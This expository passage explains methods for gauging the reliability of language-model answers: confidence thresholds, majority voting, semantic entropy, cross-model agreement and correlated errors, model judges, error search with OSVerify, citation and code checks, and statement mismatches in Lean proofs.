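On HotpotQA, of the tenth of answers each model was most confident in, the model trained this way got 66.0% right, compared with 53.5% for a model trained with the Brier penalty. On six other tests the figures were 62.0% and 53.5%. But the first model's calibration error on HotpotQA was much worse, at 0.24 compared with 0.05.

On HotpotQA questions that the compared models all got right or all got wrong, the ranking method averaged 89% confidence on right answers and 52% on wrong ones, while the Brier method averaged 45% and 39%. The Brier method's percentages were more realistic overall, but they gave a reader little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

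### Setting a threshold

A user can choose a confidence threshold by testing the model on questions of the relevant kind with known answers. The user records the model's confidence in each answer and whether it was right, then calculates the coverage (the share of answers kept) and the error rate among those answers at several thresholds. The lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate keeps the most answers.

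The same arithmetic works for forecasts. This table applies it to the 87 conjectures, treating each threshold as a rule for which problems the model should attempt. The last column is the factor by which passing the threshold multiplies the odds of a solution.

| Lowest forecast accepted | Share of problems attempted | Solved | Failure rate | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 9 of 87 | 90% | 1.0 |
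| 60% | 52% | 7 of 45 | 84% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 6 of 26 | 77% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 10% | 3 of 9 | 67% | 4.3 |

Taken literally, the forecasts imply a failure rate of at most 20% above the 80% threshold, but the actual rate was 67%. The ranking could still save effort, because attempting only the problems forecast at 70% or above would have kept six of the nine solutions and avoided more than two-thirds of the attempts. The multipliers are uncertain, because the last one depends on three solutions and some of the solved problems were closely related. The only problem with a 90% forecast remained unsolved. The model had reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove, and Khaitan and colleagues say that it repeatedly treated plausible reductions of this kind as full proofs.

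A threshold also needs testing on questions that weren't used to choose it. Luo and colleagues looked for thresholds that would give the models they had trained on HotpotQA at least 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without a threshold, the models got 57% to 59% right. The researchers chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others.

| Training reward | Threshold | Coverage, first and second set | Accuracy, first and second set |
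|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | None reached the target | – | – |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 95% | 1.7%, 1.4% | 81.0%, 72.2% |
| Ranking | 100% | 3.0%, 3.0% | 78.9%, 78.9% |

Only the ranking method met the target on the second set, but the evidence for its advantage is weak. The Brier method's coverage of 1.4% is about 18 questions. It got 13 of them right, and one more right answer would have taken it past 75%. With so few answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 88%. For the ranking method, which answered 38 questions, the range is about 64% to 89%. With either method, a person would still have to answer at least 97% of the questions.

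A confidence threshold chosen on easy questions will let through more errors on hard ones, because the model's confidence falls less than its accuracy as questions get harder. The questions used to set the threshold should be about as difficult for the model as the ones it will face.

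## Repeating the question and comparing models

A stated percentage comes from a single reply. A user can get a different measure of confidence by asking the same question several times in fresh conversations and counting how often the same answer comes back. They can also ask other models. In both cases, agreement is good evidence only if wrong answers agree much less often than right ones.

### Majority voting

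Assistants usually choose each word partly at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Majority voting means collecting several answers and keeping the most common one.

Suppose a yes-or-no question gets five independent answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

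If each answer independently has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time. If each has only a 0.4 chance, the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of nine 27%. Voting therefore improves accuracy when each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. This result is called Condorcet's jury theorem, after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the other votes are split among different wrong answers.

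For repeated answers from one model, the 0.6 must be the model's chance of being right on that particular question. Two models can each get 60% of a test right, yet voting may help only one of them. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, voting raises its score. If it instead always answers the same 60% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the rest, its score stays at 60%. This second model's votes are unanimous on every question, so a reader can't use unanimity to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

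Real models fall between these extremes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course had collected them, getting 50 answers each time they put a question to a model. Ding also ran a smaller check on Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. The table covers GPQA, the graduate-level science test, which has four options per question. The last column, calculated from the rounded figures, gives the factor by which at least 80% agreement multiplies the odds that the majority answer is right.

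| Model | Majority right, all questions | Majority right, at least 80% agreement | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to reason first | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, a larger share than the smaller versions managed, but 48% of those answers were wrong. Opus was also the most consistent Claude model, but not the most accurate. Ding suggests that post-training may be responsible, as it is for some overconfident word probabilities, but the study doesn't test this. Some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make confident errors look more common than they are.

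Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini's majority choice had the same content as before on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Anyone repeating a multiple-choice question should therefore shuffle the options each time or remove them.

Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop asking. A rule that stopped once a consensus formed used 60% fewer answers than always collecting 50, with the same error rate.

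### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when the answer is a letter or a number. Free-text answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers.
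2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A language model makes this decision.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is entropy. If a fraction p of the answers falls in a group, that group contributes −p ln p, and the semantic entropy is the sum over all groups. (A fuller version weights each answer by its word probabilities, but simple counts work about as well.)

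Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein, but the model sometimes answers G12D. The table shows four imaginary sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different wordings of "G12C" | 0 |
| Six say G12C, three G12D and one G12V | 0.90 |
| Five different targets, two answers each | 1.61 |
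| Ten different wordings of "G12D" | 0 |

For the second set, the sum is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The first and last sets have the same score, although one is entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Semantic entropy depends only on how a model's answers vary, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed the method for what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose words.

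Such errors were common enough for the method to work well on the models tested. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones. P(True), in which the model rates how likely its own answer is to be true, reached 0.70. Entropy calculated from word probabilities without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.69, as did a probe trained on labelled answers. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

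Grouping can go wrong. In one case, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, and so marked a correct answer as doubtful.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a shorter method that sorts 25 new responses by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy across the three groups. The entropy is zero whether all 25 responses support the claim or all contradict it, so a reader also needs to check which group is largest.

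### Checking with a second model

A different model might not repeat the first one's error. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. At each word or word fragment of the answer, the second model assigns a probability to what the first model wrote. If the answer has T fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the cross-model perplexity is

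exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T)/T)

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model gives to the fragments of the answer, so a high value means that the second model considered the answer unlikely. If an answer has three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.2. If the last fragment is instead a wrong date with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 5.2. A related measure, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the second model was at each position, regardless of what the first model wrote there.

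On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own word-level entropy. The next table compares these two measures with methods that need more computation, for pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points. TriviaQA is a trivia test, given here without supporting text, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

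| Method (AUROC) | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers, then compare | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers did at least as well as either measure on all three tests, and it doesn't require access to word probabilities. Cross-model perplexity takes less computation, which matters to a company monitoring millions of replies but hardly at all to someone with one important question.

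Part of the 0.90 on GSM8K probably reflects a difference in ability between the models. In some pairs, the first model solved about a quarter of the problems and the second solved 90%. With a gap that large, it makes sense to use the stronger model's answer and ignore the weaker one's.

The method can also do worse than chance. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42, even though the two models were almost equally accurate. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share. They tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

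### How often models share mistakes

Shared mistakes are common among larger models too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, which answered questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

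Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their wrong answers often match. Suppose two models each get 40% of the questions right, independently of each other. Both are right 16% of the time, and both are wrong 36% of the time. If s is the chance that two wrong answers match, the chance that a shared answer is right is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36s).

| Chance that two wrong answers match | Chance that a shared answer is right |
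|---|---|
| 60% (as Kim and colleagues observed) | 43% |
| 33% (random choice among three wrong options) | 57% |
| 1% (wrong answers widely scattered) | 98% |

At 60%, agreement raises the chance of being right by only 3 points. The last row shows why agreement on an exact number or formula can be strong evidence, if no particular mistake naturally leads to the same result. Ding's data are consistent with this. For all three GPT-4.1 models, agreement predicted correctness better on competition problems with answers from 0 to 999 than on four-option science questions.

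More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models agree often by chance alone, so a fair comparison has to correct for this. If two models are each 90% accurate and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time. An established measure of similarity takes the matches beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

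(observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

If the results matched on 91% of questions, the similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. They then grouped models by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

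These two studies cover models from 2025 and earlier. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted the questions that all of them got wrong. On the mathematics test MATH-500, there were 17 such questions out of 330, or 5.2%. Voting can't produce the right answer to these questions, because no model gave it. Strict grading may explain some of these failures, since the best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for models this strong.

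Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions both with and without the four answer options. For every question, at least one model chose the correct option, but all the models failed on the same 10 questions when the options weren't given. Some of the correct choices may have been lucky guesses, so multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look more varied in knowledge than it is.

### The effective number of opinions

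A standard formula from survey statistics converts a number of correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n opinions each have variance v and every pair has correlation c, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The average of m independent opinions has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

Ten opinions with a correlation of c = 0.5 are equivalent to m = 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent ones. Adding more opinions hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/c, which is 2 here.

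In one of Chen's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, ten repeated answers from one model are worth about 1.2 independent opinions, and answers from ten such different models are worth about 2.1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

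All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity still multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.9, because it occurred on 40% of the items that the majority got right and 10% of those it got wrong.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness left the effective number almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. People's answers were less alike. On three tests of this kind, ten human opinions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

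The formula gives the variance of an average, which doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three are wrong on a quarter of the questions if the number of wrong models is always odd (one or three, with the four possible combinations equally likely), but they are never all wrong if the number is always even. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. Chen found that estimates based on pairs of models gave less than half the true share of MATH-500 questions that all 67 models would fail.

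For just two models, there is an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If their false acceptance rates are a₁ and a₂, and their errors on false claims have correlation c, both accept a false claim with probability

a₁a₂ + c√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and both accept 81% of true ones. Acceptance by one model multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5. If the models' errors on false claims are independent, both accept 4% of false claims, and acceptance by both multiplies the odds by about 20. If those errors have a correlation of 0.25, both accept 8% of false claims, and the multiplier falls to about 10.

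The same formula shows why choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of 15 open-weight models and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, the share was slightly higher across families. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and much of the shared error arose simply because both models were inaccurate.

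### Logically related questions

A person can also ask a model different questions whose correct answers must fit together, then check whether its answers do. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The model's forecast for Argentina getting through the group stage must then be at least 50%, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through. If the model gives 40%, at least one forecast is wrong. A person can find this contradiction without knowing the tournament's result, but can't tell from it which forecast is wrong.

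Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in three areas where people can't easily judge the answers. GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a defendant bail after the researchers added crimes to the person's criminal history. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, sometimes gave very different scores to a chess position and its rotated or mirrored equivalent. Large differences were rare in random positions, but a targeted search found up to nine times as many.

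The simplest check for a forecast is to ask for the probability that an event will happen and, in a separate conversation, the probability that it won't. (In the same conversation, the model could subtract its first answer from 100.) Suppose the answers are 70% and 45%. If the model had to buy bets that pay $1 at those prices, a trader could sell it both for $1.15 and would owe exactly $1 whatever happened, a certain profit of 15 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency as this kind of profit, but in a market whose prices move as the trader bets. There, 70% and 45% give a profit of about 0.024, which fails the check because the limit is 0.01. The rule is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a few points can make a large difference to the odds.

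A model can pass such a check and still forecast badly. It would pass if it answered 50% to everything, or if it gave 90% to every event that won't happen and 10% to every event that will. Averaging 70% with the 55% implied by the other answer gives a consistent forecast of 62.5%, but that may not be better than either.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much shared error a check of this kind misses. They gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, but if both accept only the false claim, the check can't distinguish them from two models that agree on the truth. On three of the tests, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair jointly accepted was false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false.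 Training a model to be consistent makes the check weaker, because the model's remaining errors no longer contradict each other.

### When agreement is worth most

Agreement is strongest as evidence when a question has many plausible wrong answers, the models are accurate on similar questions, and they reach the answer by different routes. Five models that agree on the result of a long calculation provide better evidence than five that answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Agreement is weakest as evidence when a popular misconception or an obvious but wrong shortcut could lead all the models to the same wrong answer.

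The choice of models matters more than the number. Chen compared majority votes with the best member's own answers for every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On a hard test, the vote scored 10 points lower on average, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one. When the models were similarly accurate, using one answer from each of three models beat using three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. Pairs vary widely, and the developers' names are a poor guide to how often two models make the same mistakes, so a person who regularly needs a second opinion should test several pairs on stand-in questions and count how often both models give the same wrong answer.

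Each model should answer in a fresh conversation, without seeing the others' answers. Rewording the prompt did little in Kohli's tests, so it makes more sense to vary the evidence or the method. If both models read the same mistaken article, their agreement shows only that they read it correctly. For a forecast, one model could work from how often similar events have happened and another from recent news. For a calculation, one could derive a formula and another could run a simulation. These suggestions follow from the reasons models agree, but none of these studies measured how much they lower the correlation.

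Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, however confident both answers sound. The point where their reasoning diverges is a good place to start checking.

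## Searching the answer for errors

Besides comparing answers, a reader can search a single answer for errors or ask a model judge to do it. Model judges do better when they have a specific error to examine. Some parts of an answer need no judge, because the reader can verify them with a source, a calculation or a proof checker.

### Judges without the right answer

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested how well models judge answers about perovskite solar cells, an alternative to silicon ones. They used 755 questions whose right answers, such as the median efficiency of a group of cells, they could compute from the records of 45,441 devices. Six systems answered every question, all using the model Qwen3-14B but looking up information in different ways. Of their 4,530 answers, 20.4% were right.

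Three judges then marked the answers under three conditions. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, shows how much a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

| Judge | What it received besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 6.2 |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 7.5 |
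| | The right answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | Over 600 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 1.3 |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 2.0 |
| | The right answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% | 1.3 |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 2.2 |
| | The right answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 5.5 |

Without the right answer, Claude's verdicts matched the truth 84.9% of the time, but marking every answer wrong would have scored 79.6%. Han and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which has the same formula as the previous section's measure of similarity between models: 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude's kappa was 0.557 without the right answer and 0.982 with it. When Claude passed an answer without seeing the right one, the chance that the answer was right rose from 20% to 62%. A pass from either Qwen judge raised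 it only to about 25%.

Retrieved material hardly helped Claude. Each question had at most eight passages, too few to confirm a median over hundreds of devices.

One of the six systems could also query the database of device records. It was the most accurate, with 52.6% of its answers right, but its mistakes were the hardest to catch. Without extra information, Claude accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. Showing Claude the queries and their results cut this to 26.0%, as Claude noticed some faulty queries, such as one that calculated a mean instead of a median. Giving Claude the right answer cut it to 0.8%.

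A judge can get the overall success rate right while misjudging many individual answers. With the retrieved material, Claude marked 20.8% of all answers as right, almost exactly the true share, because it rejected about as many right answers as it accepted wrong ones. Asking it again would not have exposed many of these mistakes, since it repeated its verdict on 97.7% of the 300 answers it marked a second time.

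### Judges marking their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones from other models. Goel and colleagues found a broader form of it, in which judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to the judges' own.

A judge may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. A fair test would compare how often it accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers to the same questions. That comparison isn't possible in the solar-cell study, because Qwen3-14B wrote every answer. But the results suggest that self-preference is not the only cause of leniency. One of the six systems looked nothing up, and only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, but Qwen3-8B, which wrote none of them, accepted 91.3%. Both judges ranked this system first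 of the six.

Qwen3-8B may have been lenient because it is a weaker judge, or because models from the same family make the same mistakes. Either way, the model that wrote an answer is a poor choice to check it, and so is a smaller model from the same family.

### Proposing errors and testing them

A judge that receives a whole solution has to find any errors and also decide whether they matter. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate the two jobs in a method called OSVerify:

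1. A model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each half again. Counting the whole solution and the halves, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors. It can see the question and the full solution, and it must quote the faulty text, explain why it is wrong and explain how the error undermines the conclusion.
3. A model then considers each proposed error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It makes this decision 16 times.
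4. The solution's score is the largest number of "serious" verdicts that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

If three proposed errors receive 1, 3 and 14 "serious" verdicts, the solution's score is 14, the highest of the three. The counts aren't averaged because one serious error is enough to invalidate a proof, and an average would hide it.

The third step is necessary because a thorough search raises many false alarms, and models tend to agree with hints, including proposed errors. Users can limit these false alarms by running the method on valid solutions and setting the threshold based on their scores.

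Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on 94 solutions to the first 20 First Proof problems. Human graders had found 35 valid and 59 invalid. The researchers used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a case where the problems are too hard for the judge.

The model's verdicts on whole solutions had an AUROC of 0.68, and its verdicts on proposed errors had an AUROC of 0.90. These figures are not directly comparable. The first measures how well the model separated valid solutions from invalid ones. The second measures how well it separated serious errors from minor or imaginary ones, as classified by GPT-6 Astra, and excludes any errors the search missed. The complete method's rejection rates are a better guide to its value.

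### What experts still have to read

Experts have to read every solution that passes, so a filter's value depends on how many wrong ones it removes. The number of solutions they read for each valid one they keep is 1 divided by the chance that a passing solution is valid. Using the base rate p, false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate r from the first section, this is

1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r))

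If 5% of the candidate solutions are valid and the filter rejects 5% of the valid ones, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20a. The table shows its values for the First Proof results. "Voting" means taking 16 verdicts on the whole solution and rejecting it if enough are negative.

| Method | Invalid solutions rejected | Odds multiplier | Solutions read per valid one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |
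| Voting | 35.9% | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify, trained | 62.3% | 2.5 | 8.5 |

For the trained version, Nie and colleagues rewarded the model for correct decisions about proposed errors in solutions to competition problems.

The trained version reduces experts' reading more when valid solutions are rarer. If only 1% of candidates were valid, experts would read about 68 solutions for each valid one with voting and 40 with the trained version. If half were valid, they would read 1.7 with voting and 1.4 with the trained version.

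Increasing the number of verdicts on each whole solution from 16 to 64 did not close the gap, as voting's rejection rate stayed at about 36%. Rejecting a solution if any one of the 16 verdicts was negative would have thrown out more than 10% of the valid solutions.

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions they tested the methods on, which makes all the methods look better than they would in use. In a separate test on competition problems, they chose the thresholds using 100 valid solutions to other problems, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. To meet the same target, voting needed a threshold so high that it rejected no solutions.

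The researchers also ran OSVerify with leading commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area. In every preprint, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed and that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions remained valid after revision, so a confirmed error in a proof does not mean that its conclusion is false. Because every preprint contained a real mistake, this test doesn't measure how often OSVerify would reject a flawless paper.

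A person can do something similar in a chat window by asking the model to list possible errors in the answer, with a quotation for each, and then starting a new conversation to test each one, with the question and the full answer included. The error rates in the table won't apply to this shortened version, but it gives the person a few exact passages to examine instead of a general verdict.

### Claims that can be settled outside the model

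Some claims in an answer can be settled without asking a model for its opinion. Suppose a model says that the median efficiency of tin-based solar cells rose from 8% to 11% after 2021, cites a review article for the second figure, and predicts that tin will overtake lead by 2032. (The figures are invented.)

| Claim | Outside check | What a pass leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The review article gives 11% | Open the article and find the figure | Whether the article is right |
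| The median rose from 8% to 11% | Calculate both medians from the device records | Whether the calculation includes the right cells |
| Tin will overtake lead by 2032 | None until 2032 | Whether the forecast is right |

Passing the first two checks says little about the third claim. A model can report the past accurately and still forecast badly.

Checking many claims also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, the check wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently, and the reader discards any answer with a rejected claim. An answer with 20 true claims then passes only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). An answer with one false claim, which the check catches 80% of the time, passes 14% of the time (0.98¹⁹ × 0.2). Passing therefore multiplies the odds that all the claims are true, rather than one being false, by 4.9. Checking only the doubtful claim would have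 raised the odds by the same factor, but checking all 20 makes the reader discard a third of the fully correct answers. The reader could recover many of these by re-examining each rejected claim before discarding the answer.

#### Citations

A cited source may not exist, may not contain the claim, or may contain a weaker claim than the answer needs. Searching for the title catches only the first fault. The First Proof solution that relied on a result about "almost every" starting shape had the third.

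Even expert checkers can miss invented sources. Nie and colleagues re-examined 42 competition solutions that expert annotators had labelled valid and found serious faults in five. One of the five relied on a theorem that does not exist.

Automatic citation checkers help with long reference lists, but when fabrications are rare, most of their flags are false alarms, as the *HALLMARK* figures in the first section show. Readers should therefore open a flagged source before rejecting it.

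#### Code and special cases

Running code can give a reliable result, but only for the calculation the code performs. In the solar-cell study, some faulty queries used a filter so loose that it mixed lead-free tin cells with tin–lead ones. Such a query runs without an error message and returns a precise number for the wrong set of cells. A reader can test a query by running it on ten records and comparing the output with a result worked out by hand.

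The solution to some research problems is an object that a program can test, such as an arrangement of points with a certain property. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that come with such programs. If a model's solution passes the program's test, a mathematician must still confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the headline count.

A special case can disprove a general claim. Another of the five faulty solutions concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It included the false claim that every cut must then run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half cut in two vertically. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, yet no three pieces share a corner. A reader could find this counterexample by drawing, without understanding the rest of the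 proof.

A special case that works is much weaker evidence than one that fails. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If half of all wrong formulas fail a test and every right one passes, passing only doubles the odds that a formula is right, while failing proves it wrong.

### Formal proof

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. But *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* stresses that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". If the formal statement differs from the original question, a valid proof may leave that question unanswered.

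Suppose the original claim is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A model translates it into Lean and makes one of the mistakes in this table. Each mistake produces a statement that is true and easy to prove.

| Mistake | Resulting statement |
|---|---|
| Added restriction | Every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes |
| Weaker conclusion | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers |
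| Impossible assumption | Every even number above 2 that is also odd is the sum of two primes |

The last statement is true because no number is both even and odd, which leaves no cases to prove. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 4,833 possible faults in five widely used sets of Lean problems. A computer could confirm 398 of them, including vacuous theorems and false statements.

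A definition can also cause a mismatch. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem from the first section depends on what it means for two points to be one unit apart. If someone writes the points as pairs of real numbers, Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, by default measures distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, not as ordinary straight-line distance. Four colours are then enough, because one can divide the plane into unit squares and colour them in a repeating two-by-two block of four colours. Lean would accept a proof of this, although the real problem needs at least five colours.

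#### How a few mismatches can spoil many certificates

Even if few statements are faulty, they can account for a large share of the proofs that Lean accepts, because a faulty statement can be much easier to prove. Suppose someone translates 1,000 open problems into Lean and accidentally makes 20 of them easy. A model proves all 20 and about 29 (3%) of the other 980. Lean accepts 49 proofs, and 20 of them, or 41%, are of the wrong statement. The misread Erdős problems in Google DeepMind's trial were a similar case without Lean.

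Older results show mismatches were once common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) tested systems that had to translate competition problems into Lean and then prove them, and counted a proof only if it corresponded to the original problem. The best systems succeeded about 36% of the time. Researchers had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would give 67% for both steps together if they were independent.

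Translation has improved greatly since then, though not evenly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but that the results were full of errors. In September, Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with a large group of AI agents, and experts concluded that the work was sound. By November, Anthropic could repeat it in 30 hours.

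#### Checking the statement

*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises what Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, considers necessary for a valid Lean proof of a major result:

- The statement matches a trusted version of the theorem.
- The complete code compiles cleanly.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in question.
- A separate, independent kernel also accepts the proof.

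The second and third conditions guard against unfinished proofs. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that code can compile even though its central theorem depends on a "sorry" elsewhere in the project or is weaker than the theorem in the paper.

Checking the first condition takes human judgment, but it is usually far less work than reading the proof. The reader needs to understand the statement and every definition it uses. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI model to check both for subtle errors. Someone who can't read Lean can have a model translate the formal statement into plain language in a fresh conversation, without showing it the original question, and then compare the translation with that question. It also helps to test the definitions on simple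 examples, such as two points whose distance is easy to calculate.

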